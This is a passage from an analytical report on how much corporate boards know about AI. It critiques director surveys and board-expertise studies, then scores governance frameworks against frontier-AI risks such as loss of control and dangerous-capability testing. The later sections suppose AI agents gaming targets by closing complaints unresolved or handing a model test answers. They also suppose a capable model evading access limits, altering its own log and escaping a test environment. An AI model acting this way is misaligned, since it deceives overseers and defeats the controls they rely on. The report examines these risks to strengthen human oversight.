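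| BDO, reported by Compliance Week | Reported November 2026 | Company directors | What challenges do boards face? | Keeping pace with AI is a top challenge |

One board could easily appear in most of these rows. Suppose nine of a bank's ten directors have attended a two-hour workshop on AI, and the tenth once ran a software company. One of the nine might tell Deloitte that the board's knowledge is limited, tell Corporate Board Member that it has no strong expertise, and choose AI from PwC's list of skills to strengthen. She might still tell WTW that her colleagues can oversee the bank's AI. All four answers would be honest, but headlines based on them could describe the board as either ignorant or capable.

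### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Only Deloitte and WTW have asked boards nearly the same question about their AI knowledge twice, and both found an improvement. Their surveys covered different periods and kinds of respondent, which makes it more likely that boards have become more familiar with AI, or at least feel that they have.

Boards are also discussing AI more. The share with AI on the agenda at every meeting rose from 14% to 17% between Deloitte's surveys. By the last quarter of 2025 it was 26%, according to Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), for which the consulting firm and the recruitment network BoardProspects surveyed 772 board members. Some of the increase from 17% to 26% may come from the change of survey.

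Over the same period, directors became less satisfied with what their boards could do. The clearest sign is that PwC's figure for insufficient expertise nearly doubled. The job has probably grown faster than directors' knowledge. In 2024 a bank's board might have been judging a chatbot that answered questions, and in 2026 an agent that can move customers' money. A director could have learned a lot in those two years and still be further from understanding what her company does with AI than when she started.

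Learning can also make people more aware of what they don't know. If that happened on many boards, some of the rise in dissatisfaction would be good news. The surveys can't separate the two explanations because none of them tracked individual directors over time and tested what they had learned.

### Differences between countries and industries

Deloitte published a single worldwide figure for boards' knowledge in each survey, so evidence on individual countries comes from smaller surveys with different questions. Boards in Bermuda seem to put little weight on AI when they recruit. In PwC's *Caribbean Corporate Governance Survey 2026* (2026), 7% of respondents there said their boards prioritised AI expertise when choosing directors, while 59% said they favoured knowledge of the industry. But PwC's *A true test of leadership* (2026) reports that the survey had only 154 respondents across the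 Caribbean, so the Bermuda figures must be based on fairly few people.

Governance professionals in Asia reported more effort to find such expertise. In an early 2026 survey reported by TechNode Global, 68% called digital technology skills a critical need for their boards. Directors had to take AI training at 31% of the organisations, and 28% had recruited directors with AI expertise. By comparison, 10% of Deloitte's respondents worldwide said in 2025 that their boards were adding specialists. Asian boards may be ahead on recruitment, but they also had an extra year to recruit, and "AI expertise" can describe many different careers.

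Saudi boards seem to be ahead in discussing how to govern AI. Arab News' *Middle East boards leading UK, US on AI governance plans* (2026) describes a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in the Middle East, Britain, the United States and the Nordic countries. In Saudi Arabia, 68% of directors were reviewing which decisions people should make and which AI should make, and another 26% had already discussed it. The question is important, but a director can take part in such a review with a poor grasp of what AI does well.

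In the 2026 Willis survey, 71% of North American respondents considered AI a very or extremely important risk for directors and officers, compared with 56% of respondents worldwide. Willis did not publish the skills figure by region in the same announcement, so North Americans' greater concern could come from knowing more about AI, knowing less, or living in a country where shareholders sue more often.

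There is even less evidence on how boards' knowledge of AI varies by industry. Financial services supplied 29% of Deloitte's respondents in 2025, manufacturing 15% and technology 8%, but Deloitte gives one figure for all their boards. WTW ranks risks by industry but doesn't break down its question on skills that way, and its list of industries has no separate category for technology.

### The boards of companies that develop AI

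No published survey appears to report separately on the boards of companies that develop AI, let alone those of frontier developers. Deloitte's technology group in 2025 had about 56 people and could have included directors of companies that sell phones, accounting software or IT support. PwC, Corporate Board Member and BDO surveyed only directors of public companies, so their results would not cover a developer that hasn't listed its shares.

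These surveys therefore don't show how much the boards of frontier developers know about AI, and it would be a mistake to say that two thirds of them know little. Their directors may well know far more than average, since their companies' whole business is AI and some of them may have worked in the industry, but they may also have gaps that matter more.

A survey of frontier developers alone would be difficult to run. There are so few of these companies that readers could probably work out who had said what, and directors might refuse to answer or avoid saying anything embarrassing. Deloitte's question would also be too easy for them. A director who had spent 20 years running software companies could truthfully call her board "highly knowledgeable and experienced" even if none of its members had read the results of a test for dangerous abilities. It would be better to ask directors whether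 they could explain what such a test had found, what it could have missed, and which result would make them vote against releasing the model.

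## How far can the figures be trusted, and does AI knowledge on a board matter?

The surveys described so far, by Deloitte, WTW, PwC and others, asked directors, and sometimes executives, to rate their own knowledge of AI or their board's, and none tested that knowledge. A director who knows very little about AI can't judge whether a board's knowledge is "moderate" or "limited", because that requires some idea of how much there is to know.

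Survey firms could easily add a short test, asking, for example, whether a model can give different answers to the same question, or whether a system that passed its tests at launch can get worse afterwards. NACD's certificate already ends in an exam, and anonymous results from it would be better evidence than self-ratings, though people who pay about $4,000 to study AI are probably more interested in it than most directors.

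### What the questions measured

In 2024 Deloitte published separate figures for boards with limited, minimal and no knowledge of AI, but the second edition of its report gives only their combined share, 66%. The share of boards with no knowledge could have stayed the same while some boards with limited knowledge moved up to "moderate".

Deloitte also describes the total in three ways: 66% of respondents' boards have limited to no knowledge or experience, 66% of respondents think their boards "don't know enough about AI", and two thirds of respondents have limited to no knowledge themselves. The survey question was about how much the board knew, so the last two descriptions don't match it. A bakery chain's board could have limited knowledge of AI and still know enough, and a director who knows a lot about AI could sit on a board that knows little.

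PwC's 71% has a different weakness, because it comes from lists of up to three skills to strengthen. Such a list shows a board's most pressing needs rather than how much it knows, so a board that knew nothing about AI might leave it out if it had three more urgent gaps.

Executives answered a similar question very differently. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of 523 executives that PwC ran with the Conference Board, asked which areas of expertise they would add to their boards within 12 months. They could choose up to three from a list of 14, and no area got more than 32%, so at most 32% of executives chose AI, compared with 71% of directors. The two groups may disagree, but the wording probably explains much of the difference, because a board can "strengthen" a skill with a training day, while "adding" expertise suggests recruiting someone.

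In the same report, PwC claims that 99% of executives think boards should use AI in their oversight. PwC had asked them how their board "could best leverage AI", and offered a list of uses plus the option of saying that the board should not use it. Only 1% chose that option, so the 99% includes any executive who merely thought AI might help with preparing agendas. PwC contrasts this figure with the 35% of directors whose boards already use AI for oversight, and calls the difference an "adoption gap". But with almost any useful tool, more people can think of a use for it than already use it.

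### Who answered

If both of Deloitte's groups had been random samples, the 95% margin of error for its 13-point fall, from 79% of 468 respondents to 66% of 695, would be:

1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 468 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 695) ≈ 0.051

That is about 5 points, so the real fall would probably be between 8 and 18 points, and chance alone would not easily explain it.

But the formula accounts only for random sampling error, and Deloitte doesn't say that it drew either sample at random. Nor does it report how many people it invited or how many declined. Suppose that two thirds of the 2025 respondents answered just as people had in 2024, and the other third came from a group keener on AI, in which only 40% reported limited knowledge or less. The overall share would be 66%, even if no board had learned anything. A real improvement is still more likely than not, but nobody can say how large it was.

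Executives made up 14% of Deloitte's sample in 2024 and 16% in 2025. This change is too small to explain the fall, but including executives makes the figure for directors alone uncertain. In 2025 it could have been anywhere from about 60%, if every executive called the board's knowledge limited or worse, to about 79%, if none did.

Executives are a much larger part of Protiviti's survey, *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), in which 36% of the 772 respondents were executives with no board seat. Protiviti nevertheless headed its press release with the claim that only 26% of "directors" discuss AI at every board meeting. It also concedes that some respondents may have counted only discussions by the full board and not those in committees, in which case the 26% would understate how often directors discuss AI.

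### Who runs the surveys

Most of these firms sell something that a worried board might buy. Deloitte, PwC, BCG and Protiviti advise companies on AI, and NACD sells courses. Protiviti's partner, BoardProspects, runs a marketplace for recruiting directors. PwC found that 90% of executives saw room to improve their board's assessments of its own performance. It recommends hiring an independent third party to help with these assessments, and it sells board assessments itself.

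The numbers may still be accurate. These firms can run such surveys partly because they know many directors. Their commercial interest probably affects the choice of questions and headlines more than the accuracy of the numbers. "A third of boards now have at least moderate knowledge of AI" would have been an equally accurate summary of Deloitte's second survey, but it would have given boards little reason to buy training.

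### What executives think of their boards

One way to check self-ratings is to ask somebody else. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members in March 2026. Their companies had revenues of at least $100 million, and about three quarters of the respondents came from private companies.

The 75% of directors who rated their understanding of AI favourably were comparing it with their peers'. Most of the rest said they were behind some peers but learning. These answers don't show how much any director knows, because even if none of them understood AI, they could all truthfully say they were level with their peers.

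Nearly 40% of the chief executives said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was reshaping growth strategy, and more than a third said their boards overestimated what AI could replace. Both criticisms concern directors' business judgement as much as their technical knowledge. BCG doesn't report matching chief executives with directors of the same companies, so the two groups may have been describing different boards.

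Chief executives aren't neutral judges either. About 60% of them said their boards were rushing the company's AI transformation, and a chief executive who feels rushed has a reason to blame the board's ignorance of AI.

BCG's suggestion that directors who are less sure of their knowledge are more impatient to adopt AI is based on far too few people. Its chart covers directors who said they were uncertain of their knowledge, apparently about 2% of the 274, or five or six people. Their answers were 40%, 20% and 40%, which is what five people would produce by splitting two, one and two.

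PwC has a more useful result on how position affects ratings, although it concerns boards' effectiveness in general, not AI. Overall, 41% of executives rated their board excellent or good. The figure was 95% among executives who sat on the board, 71% among non-members who attended every meeting, and 17% among those who rarely dealt with the board. PwC suggests that people closer to a board have a more nuanced view of it. They do see more of it, but a 95% approval rate doesn't suggest a nuanced view, and the members were partly rating themselves.

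Surveys of boards' AI knowledge rely mainly on board members. If they rate that knowledge as generously as the executives PwC surveyed rated effectiveness, boards know even less about AI than Deloitte's figures suggest.

### How figures change as people repeat them

McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* (Baig, Dave and colleagues, December 2025) attributed Deloitte's 66% to "a global survey of directors", although Deloitte had also surveyed executives. Its footnote cites both Deloitte's post on a Harvard Law School forum and a McKinsey board survey from 2024. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* then credited the 66% to "McKinsey's survey of directors".

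A reader who skips the footnote could easily make this mistake, and the second source in the footnote doesn't help. Anyone who saw the figure under both names could easily think two separate surveys had found the same thing.

The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* misreports BCG's survey more seriously. It says that three quarters of board members rated their AI knowledge as "adequate" and that nearly 40% of chief executives disagreed. BCG asked directors how they stood among their peers, and the 40% figure was about growth strategy. The article presents these two unrelated answers as a direct dispute over whether directors know enough.

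The older Deloitte figure also changed when it was repeated. An article in Corporate Board Member quotes a Deloitte executive as saying that 79% of board members report limited or no AI knowledge. Deloitte's survey asked about whole boards, and some respondents were not board members.

### How many boards have an AI expert?

Instead of asking directors to rate themselves, researchers can read the directors' biographies. But companies write those biographies, and researchers have to decide what counts as AI expertise, so their estimates of how many directors have it differ enormously.

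Axios reports that 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI-related expertise. Financial Newswire's *Board oversight of AI still low* attributes a 13% figure to ISS-Corporate. The figure seems to come from ISS-Corporate's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, which covers proxy statements filed between September 2022 and September 2023. If so, it was more than two years old when Axios called it recent.

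Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In ISS data from June 2026, 68% of S&P 500 companies had at least one non-executive director with an "AI skill". ISS gives this label to anyone whose company discloses that they have experience in AI, machine learning or a related topic, so it covers many people who would not call themselves experts.

Of the directors with this label, 62% joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, about the same proportion as among all non-executive directors, so most were not hired in response to the AI boom that followed ChatGPT. Companies have probably started to mention AI in the biographies of directors they already had, rather than recruiting hundreds of AI specialists.

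ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers a wider group of 3,048 US companies, 16% of which disclosed a director with AI skills. This may be consistent with Morgan Stanley's result, because the wider group includes many small companies. The Conference Board's figures are harder to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise in 2025, while Morgan Stanley's figure for non-executive directors a year later was 17%.

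The most carefully explained count comes from MSCI, a firm that compiles stock indexes and rates companies for investors. *Enhancing AI Governance*, by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, covers 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 read each director's biography and voted on whether it showed substantial professional or academic expertise in AI. Board experience and bachelor's degrees didn't count. By June 2025, 25% of the boards had an expert, up from 15% at the end of 2021.

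| Source | Companies | What counted | Boards with at least one | Share of directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS-Corporate, apparently 2022–23 | S&P 500 | AI-related expertise | 13% | Not given |
| Tufford and colleagues, June 2025 | 1,120 in developed countries | Substantial professional or academic expertise | 25% | 2% |
| PR Newswire, for 2025 | S&P 500 | Disclosed AI expertise | Not given | 2.7% |
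| ISS, January 2026 | 3,048 in the US | Disclosed AI skills | 16% | Not given |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | S&P 500 | Experience in AI, machine learning or a related topic | 68% | 17% of non-executives |

Tufford and colleagues checked GPT-5 against human analysts on 254 biographies and estimated that it was 97% accurate. But only about 2% of the directors were experts, so a program that labelled every director a non-expert would have been about 98% accurate. It would have been more useful to know how many of the experts GPT-5 missed. The count of experts may also be too low, because 21% of the directors had no published biography and the researchers treated all of them as non-experts.

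Suppose a bank director was once the technology chief of a retailer that used machine learning to predict demand. ISS could easily credit her with an AI skill while MSCI did not class her as an expert. Neither label would show whether she could judge a test of the bank's AI customer-service agent.

### The MIT study

The best-known evidence that AI knowledge on a board benefits the company comes from the Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Digitally Savvy Boards*, Weill, Woerner and colleagues (2025) analysed the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 listed US companies with revenues above $1 billion. They searched for 162 keywords derived from 31 base words and phrases, including "AI", "privacy technology" and "technology ethics". They called a board "digitally and AI savvy" if at least three of its directors qualified. About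 26% of boards met this threshold.

They then compared the companies' return on equity, which is annual profit divided by the value of the shareholders' stake. Companies with savvy boards averaged 10.9 percentage points above their industry average, and the rest averaged 3.8 points below it. The two figures are one finding, because if 26% of companies average 10.9 points above, the other 74% must average about 3.8 points below for the differences to cancel out.

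McKinsey and Axios both say that companies with savvy boards beat their "peers" by 10.9 points. This understates the gap between companies with and without savvy boards, which is 14.7 points. The researchers compared each company with its industry and describe no adjustment for size, growth or debt, so the "peers" may have differed in those respects too.

A gap of 14.7 points is suspiciously large. A board that meets a few times a year is unlikely to raise returns by that much, and the gap could have several more ordinary explanations.

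One is company size. Companies with savvy boards had market values averaging $15.5 billion above their industry average, and large companies tend to have larger boards, which are more likely to include three qualifying directors. If 15% of all directors had the right keywords and companies chose directors at random, about 26% of twelve-member boards would pass, compared with about 11% of eight-member boards, purely because of their size.

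Financial success may also precede the appointment of directors with AI experience, because profitable companies can recruit them more easily. The performance data run from the start of 2021 to early 2024, and more than half of that period came before ChatGPT, so good oversight of generative AI can't explain much of the difference. Debt can also distort the comparison, because a company that borrows to buy back its own shares reduces shareholders' equity and so raises its return on equity without running its business any better.

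The study's history is another reason for caution. In 2019 the centre used 275 keywords about digital technology and found that 24% of boards were savvy and that their companies performed about 30% better on several measures. When the researchers applied the same keywords in 2024, 72% of boards counted as savvy and the link with performance was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again after they wrote a new list of keywords that included newer types of AI.

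Weill and colleagues think digital knowledge had become so common that it no longer gave companies an advantage. That is plausible, but changing a measure after it has stopped working makes it more likely that a result will appear by chance. Both lists may also have reflected whatever experience was in demand at the time, which the most successful companies would have been the first to get.

The 2019 study found that companies with only one or two savvy directors performed no better than those with none. One board chair said that when his board had two, "they talked mostly to each other". The finding fits NACD's advice against relying on a lone expert, though it has the same weaknesses as the study's main result.

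### Does discussing AI improve returns?

Protiviti's survey links returns on AI to how often boards discuss it, not to what directors know. Among respondents who saw high returns from AI, 63% said their boards discussed it at every meeting, compared with 13% of those who saw low returns.

The group reporting high returns was only 18% of the sample, or about 139 people. Protiviti had asked respondents to choose the description that best reflected their "perception" of what AI had earned so far, but in its press release it stated that organisations whose boards regularly address AI "have realized significantly higher returns".

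A board deciding whether to discuss AI more often would want to know whether organisations whose boards do so are more likely to report high returns. Calculated from Protiviti's percentages, about 43% of organisations whose boards discussed AI at every meeting reported high returns, compared with about 9% of the others. The difference is large, but more than half of the organisations whose boards discussed AI at every meeting did not report high returns.

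Protiviti reverses a statistic in its first key finding. It says that 95% of organisations that are confident about integrating AI into their operations see significant returns, but its chart shows that 95% of organisations with high returns are confident. About 30% of the confident organisations see such returns.

The type of company probably explains some of the link. AI is on every agenda at 55% of technology, media and telecommunications companies, more than double the overall rate, and these companies may find it easier to use AI profitably. Good results could also lead to more discussion, because managers like to present them. Since the same person answered both questions, an AI enthusiast might remember both more discussion and better returns.

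Morgan Stanley offers weaker evidence from public statements. In the second quarter of 2026, 24% of S&P 500 companies told investors about a measurable benefit from AI. The bank says the industries where this was most common "broadly" mirror those with the most AI skills on their boards. Communication services doesn't fit this pattern, as it ranked second for reported benefits, at 44% of companies, but second from last for boards with three or more AI-skilled directors, at 15%.

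### Does AI expertise make companies safer?

The studies by MIT, Protiviti, Morgan Stanley and MSCI don't measure accidents, injuries or any other harm from AI. Protiviti comes nearest with a question about confidence, which people can have even when something is about to go wrong. In the group with high returns, 93% were confident in their organisation's strategy for deploying AI responsibly and ethically, compared with 42% in the group with low returns.

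Only 9% of the 3,048 companies ISS studied disclosed a policy on developing, deploying and monitoring AI. In the five industries with the most directors with AI skills, companies with such a director were more likely to have a policy, but many still had none. The link may exist only because some companies disclose more about everything, and a written policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

MSCI's researchers tried to identify boards where an expert was in a position to make a difference. They counted an expert as "integrated" if she met four further conditions:

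- she was independent of management and of any controlling shareholder;
- she owned at least $150,000 of the company's shares, or the company had a share-ownership policy for directors;
- she sat on fewer than four boards;
- she had a leadership role on the board, or a seat on a committee responsible for audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk.

Only 14% of boards had such a director, and 156 of the 286 experts qualified. The conditions are reasonable but only a rough guide to influence. An expert who sat only on a technology committee would fail the last condition, even if that committee oversaw all the company's AI. European investors told MSCI that the shareholding condition would unfairly mark down boards in countries that seldom pay directors in shares. MSCI also didn't test whether companies with integrated experts had better results.

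Tufford and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed study by Hasija and others, in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 2025, as evidence that qualified directors prevent harm. It found less misconduct at companies whose lead independent director combined expertise, independence, motivation and enough time. This is encouraging, but it concerns the general quality of one senior director, not knowledge of AI. The link may also arise because well-run companies are better at both choosing lead directors and avoiding misconduct.

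Expertise could even make oversight worse. Like NACD, Tufford and colleagues warn that other directors may defer to the expert, and they draw on work by Shapira and Nili about specialist directors. A study that only counted experts would miss this, because it would treat a board that deferred to its expert the same as one that questioned her.

Severe harm is also hard to study because it is rare. Suppose one company in a thousand had a serious AI accident each year. A study as large as MIT's would include about three accidents a year, with fewer than one on average at a company with a savvy board. Researchers would need decades of data, and by then the technology and the directors would have changed.

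Researchers could learn more quickly from smaller failures. At banks that use AI customer-service agents, they could count how often an agent acted on the wrong account, measure how long the board took to hear about it, and record whether the directors then asked for changes. If the researchers also gave those directors a short test, they could see whether boards that knew more about AI responded better.

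## Do the frameworks cover catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

Directors' associations and proxy advisers wrote their advice mainly for companies like the bank, and very little of it deals with how a new model could cause a catastrophe. The Institute of Directors (IoD) comes closest, largely because of one question and an entry in its glossary. Directors of a frontier developer would still find some of the other advice useful, especially on who may stop a project and on harm to the public.

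### Eight criteria

A document that prepared directors to oversee a frontier developer would cover:

1. companies that train AI models, as well as those that buy or use them;
2. misuse that could kill many people, such as help with making a biological weapon;
3. loss of human control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't readily stop or correct it;
4. tests for dangerous capabilities, which measure whether a model could do serious harm rather than whether it does its job well;
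5. theft of model weights, which would let the thief run the model without the developer's safeguards;
6. risk from a new model that the developer's own staff use before its release;
7. the board's power to delay or stop a project;
8. harm to people outside the company.

In the table below, "yes" means a document gives the board something to ask or do about the matter itself. "Partly" means it offers something close, which a developer's board could adapt. General advice on cyber security doesn't count towards the fifth criterion, because nearly every document has some and it would apply equally to any other computer system.

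The marks for the NACD report are based on Kenny and Denzel's account of the commission's ten recommendations. The marks for the certificate are based on NACD's one-line descriptions of the modules. Only people who enrol can see the course itself, so a "no" there means only that the description doesn't mention the subject. The marks for the World Economic Forum are based on its toolkit's introduction, module summaries and governance module. The toolkit's separate modules on risk and ethics may cover more.

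| Criterion | NACD report | NACD certificate | AICD guide | IoD paper | World Economic Forum toolkit | Glass Lewis policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies that train models | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 2. Mass-casualty misuse | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| 3. Loss of human control | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| 4. Tests for dangerous capabilities | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
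| 5. Theft of model weights | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| 6. Internal use before release | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| 7. Power to delay or stop | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| 8. Harm to people outside | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A frontier developer differs most from a bank on the second to sixth criteria. For these, the table has no "yes" marks and eight "partly" marks, five of them for the IoD.

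Some of these marks were close calls. The next table gives the hardest one for each criterion and the passage that decided it.

| Criterion | Document | Deciding passage | Mark and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies that train models | AICD guide | Directors' duties cover a company's "development and use of AI systems" | Partly, because the guide's operating model is for "AI deployment and use" |
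| 2. Mass-casualty misuse | AICD guide | Examples of malicious use include scams and "AI-powered cyber attacks" | No, because none of the examples involves mass casualties |
| 3. Loss of human control | IoD paper | "Can humans intervene or override outcomes if needed?" | Partly, because the question is about single decisions, such as refusing a loan |
| 4. Tests for dangerous capabilities | AICD guide | "AI threat modelling, red-teaming, and penetration testing" | No, because these appear as ways to find weaknesses that an attacker could use |
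| 5. Theft of model weights | IoD paper | "Encryption and access controls around training data, model outputs, and logs" | Partly, because the list protects nearly everything except the weights |
| 6. Internal use before release | IoD paper | Tests must come before a system is "deployed across the organisation" | Partly, because the tests are for ethics, performance and legal compliance |
| 7. Power to delay or stop | World Economic Forum toolkit | The board settles who decides what performance is unacceptable | Partly, because poor performance is only one reason to stop |
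| 8. Harm to people outside | Glass Lewis policy | Votes against directors require "material harm to shareholders" | Partly, because Glass Lewis also weighs lawsuits, fines and controversies when it judges shareholder proposals |

A more generous marker could change a few of these ratings. For example, someone who thinks a cyberattack on hospitals or power stations could kill many people might give the AICD guide a "partly" for misuse. But it would be hard to justify a "yes" on stolen model weights or dangerous capabilities for any of the six documents.

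### A smoke detector for dangerous abilities

In its checklist on data, the Institute of Directors asks boards whether they have "tripwires and monitoring tools" to alert them to "nefarious capability" and to drift in data or models. Its glossary compares a tripwire to a smoke detector. Tripwires detect signs that an AI system can produce substantially harmful material, such as "designs and plans for weapons, industrial espionage and so on".

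The checklist question that mentions a "tripwire" is the only place in the six documents where a board learns that an AI system might help somebody make a weapon. It is easy to miss because the other seven questions cover matters such as data quality and copyright, and a director who didn't look up "tripwire" could reasonably think the question was about a model becoming less accurate.

The question is a decent start for a frontier developer. A director could follow it up by asking which abilities trigger a warning, who receives it, and whether anyone then has to stop work. The IoD asks for "escalation protocols" to go with the tripwires but doesn't say what should happen once a concern has been escalated.

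A tripwire also differs from a test for dangerous capabilities, because it takes effect only after a warning sign appears, while testers search for one. They might turn off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse, give it a series of tasks involved in making a pathogen, and compare its answers with what a person could find out without it. Ideally, the developer would decide before testing which result would lead it to add safeguards or stop. A developer that relied on tripwires alone might discover a dangerous capability only when a customer used it.

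The tests in the other documents serve different purposes. The AICD and the Human Technology Institute recommend testing models for bias and to improve the quality of their output, and simulating attacks on them. A model that could explain how to make nerve gas might pass all of these tests, since it could be accurate, unbiased and hard to break into.

In the guide's foreword, Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, writes that the government's new AI Safety Institute tests and monitors emerging AI capabilities so that existing laws on matters such as personal data, children's safety and workplace safety remain fit for purpose. But the guide doesn't tell directors to ask about the results.

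Kenny and Denzel offer boards a White House list of technologies as a study guide. The list puts biotechnologies directly below generative AI, but Kenny and Denzel present it as a list of promising technologies and don't mention that the two together might help somebody cause an epidemic. The omission is understandable for most boards, which could do nothing about that risk, but it would be serious for a board whose company trains such a model.

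### Agents that go beyond their instructions

The AICD and the Human Technology Institute deserve more credit on loss of control. They describe an AI agent doing something its deployer had not "intended or authorised" as a "key risk". They say this could happen because the instructions were unclear, or because the agent misinterpreted its goal, pursued it in an unintended way, or made errors along the way.

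They add that two circumstances make this worse. When agents work with other agents or systems, coordination can fail and attackers have more places to attack. When agents work round the clock with little supervision, mistakes can go unnoticed for longer and build on one another.

At the bank, an agent told to reduce the number of open complaints might pursue that goal in an unintended way, by closing complaints without resolving any. If it ran all weekend, it could close thousands before anyone checked. A frontier developer could have the same problem with an agent told to improve a new model's test score, because the agent might find a way to give the model the answers.

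The guide's remedies are a written statement of which tasks an agent may perform, limits on what it can read, change or do, and a log of its actions. A developer needs all of these too. But the causes AICD and the Human Technology Institute list are all misunderstandings or mistakes, and their controls seem to assume that the agent will stay within them. If a very capable model got around its access limits and altered its own log, both of those controls would have failed, and the written statement wouldn't stop it.

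The guide also reprints six practices from Australia's National AI Centre. The last is to maintain human control, including the ability to intervene. This is good advice, but a director of a frontier developer would have to ask how anyone knows that intervention would still work on a more capable model.

At the end of the guide, AICD and Human Technology Institute say that in the coming years they expect personal agents that shop for their owners, more driverless vehicles and robots, AI-driven energy systems and faster drug development. The only danger among their examples is more cyber security vulnerabilities, which they pair with better defences. They say accountability and oversight "may become more complex" as AI systems do more than support decisions. That is probably true, but the guide does not mention that some of the people who build these systems worry about losing control of them.

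The World Economic Forum was even less concerned. In its 2020 introduction, it listed misuse and "unintended societal consequences" among the worries about AI, but it treated machines that think and act like people as a distant prospect, so it had little reason to discuss how a board would control one.

### Who can stop a project

The Institute of Directors is clearest about the board's power, and wants directors to keep a final veto. After reviewing test results, the board may approve a system in full, narrow its use, delay it or refuse it. The institute also wants a "clear and tested mechanism to pause, remediate, or retire" a system that later causes harm. Testing matters because a company that has never tried to switch off an important system may discover during an emergency that other systems depend on it.

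All of this is about deployment, though. An AI system at a bank can do little harm before it is deployed, but a frontier developer may face some of its largest risks earlier, while it is training a model or letting staff try it. A board that waits for a request to deploy could therefore use its veto several months late.

Kenny and Denzel warn that cheap trials can fall below the board's spending threshold, which matters even more at a frontier developer. Training a large model is expensive enough to reach the board under almost any spending rule, but giving 500 engineers access to the trained model costs so little that the same rule would miss it. Kenny and Denzel suggest that boards also consider accepted levels of risk and the effects on stakeholders. A developer could easily turn that into a rule that no one uses a new model internally until it has passed certain tests.

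The rest of their advice, by contrast, encourages innovation. One complaint from the commission was that "Big companies tend to quash early projects before they mature". Kenny and Denzel want boards to protect long-term projects from budget cuts, permit early experiments, and ask for reports that keep innovation well managed "while allowing the experiment to move ahead".

At a food company this makes sense, because a failed experiment usually costs only money. At a frontier developer, letting an experiment run too long may be far worse than ending it too soon. The commission did not write for frontier developers, and a director who had adopted the report's enthusiasm for experiments might find it harder to call for stopping one.

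Kenny and Denzel do make one suggestion that would improve safety almost anywhere, which is to create a "penalty-free culture" where directors and managers can question long-held assumptions and admit that they don't know something. A safety team that can tell the board "we don't know what this model can do" is much more useful than one that feels obliged to reassure it.

The AICD and the Human Technology Institute encourage boards to ask, "We can, but should we?", and describe how a company might approve its high-risk uses of AI, but they don't say that the board should keep a veto. Under the World Economic Forum's governance module, the board can list particular decisions that need its approval, but it has to add the dangerous ones itself.

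### Harm to people outside the company

Nearly all of the documents tell boards to consider people outside the company. Kenny and Denzel write that directors' main obligations are to the company and its shareholders, but that meeting those obligations requires attention to customers, employees and communities. AICD and the Human Technology Institute warn that small errors or biases can do significant harm when a system operates at scale, and that already vulnerable people may suffer most. The Institute of Directors wants impact assessments to cover "communities and society".

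Their examples are mostly of unfairness, misleading information and lost jobs. The IoD's examples of harm to society are data use, misinformation and systemic bias. For most companies, these are the right harms to start with. But an AI developer's board could complete the assessment without discussing the worst harm its model might cause.

The IoD also asks directors to imagine that AI has made the business obsolete, that AI's energy use conflicts with the company's climate commitments, or that the company has lost power or access to infrastructure for an extended period. A frontier developer could use the same exercise to discuss its model helping someone to kill thousands of people, but it would have to add that scenario itself because the IoD doesn't include it.

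Glass Lewis's policy covers companies that develop AI as well as those that use it. This is a strength, because Glass Lewis couldn't easily exclude a frontier developer. But the excerpts in Ervine's *Glass Lewis Issues ’25 Voting Guidelines* (2024) show that Glass Lewis generally opposes directors only after shareholders have been harmed.

A catastrophe would probably satisfy that condition, since lawsuits and new regulation would likely hurt a listed developer's share price. The policy covers near misses less well. If a model got out of its test environment for a day but did no damage and cost the company nothing, engineers would treat this as a serious warning. But shareholders would have suffered no material harm, so under the policy as Ervine quotes it, Glass Lewis would generally have no reason to oppose any directors, even those who had ignored earlier warnings.

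### The risks that directors worry about

Surveys of directors give a similar picture. In its 2026 survey, PwC asked 561 directors of US public companies which AI risks most concerned them "from a board oversight perspective". They could choose up to three:

- 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property;
- 44% chose significant investment without clear returns;
- 35% chose overreliance on AI outputs, leading to weaker human judgement.

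PwC's summary gives only these three answers, not the other options directors could have chosen, so it is unclear whether directors ranked catastrophic misuse or loss of control lower or had no chance to choose it.

Each director could choose up to three options, so the percentages could total at most 300%. The three figures above total 148%, so as many as half of all choices may have gone to other options. If these are the top three, no other option was chosen by more than 35% of directors. Up to about a third of directors could therefore have chosen a catastrophic risk without it appearing in the summary, though it would be surprising if that many had.

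The first answer also combines several risks. An AI developer's director who worried about stolen model weights would probably have chosen it, because weights are a kind of intellectual property. A retailer's director who worried about customers' credit card numbers would probably have chosen it too, and there are many more companies like the retailer. The third answer is a little closer to loss of control, because people who always accept an AI system's output have given up some control over it. But they could regain that control by paying more attention, which wouldn't work with a system they couldn't stop.

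Australian boards also put cyber security first. AICD and Human Technology Institute report that it was the most concerning AI risk for board oversight in the institute's survey of late 2025. Their table of risks "front of mind" for boards lists six: cyber security, privacy and data governance, the quality of outputs, effects on the workforce, discrimination, and staff who use AI tools without permission. A frontier developer faces all six, but it could manage them all well and still train a model that it couldn't control.

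In the Institute of Directors (IoD) survey of March 2025, the biggest barriers to adopting AI included a category called "safety and ethical risks and societal impacts", for which the IoD gives bias and fairness as examples. Directors and AI researchers can easily misunderstand each other, because a director who says her company takes AI safety seriously may mean that it checks its hiring software for discrimination.

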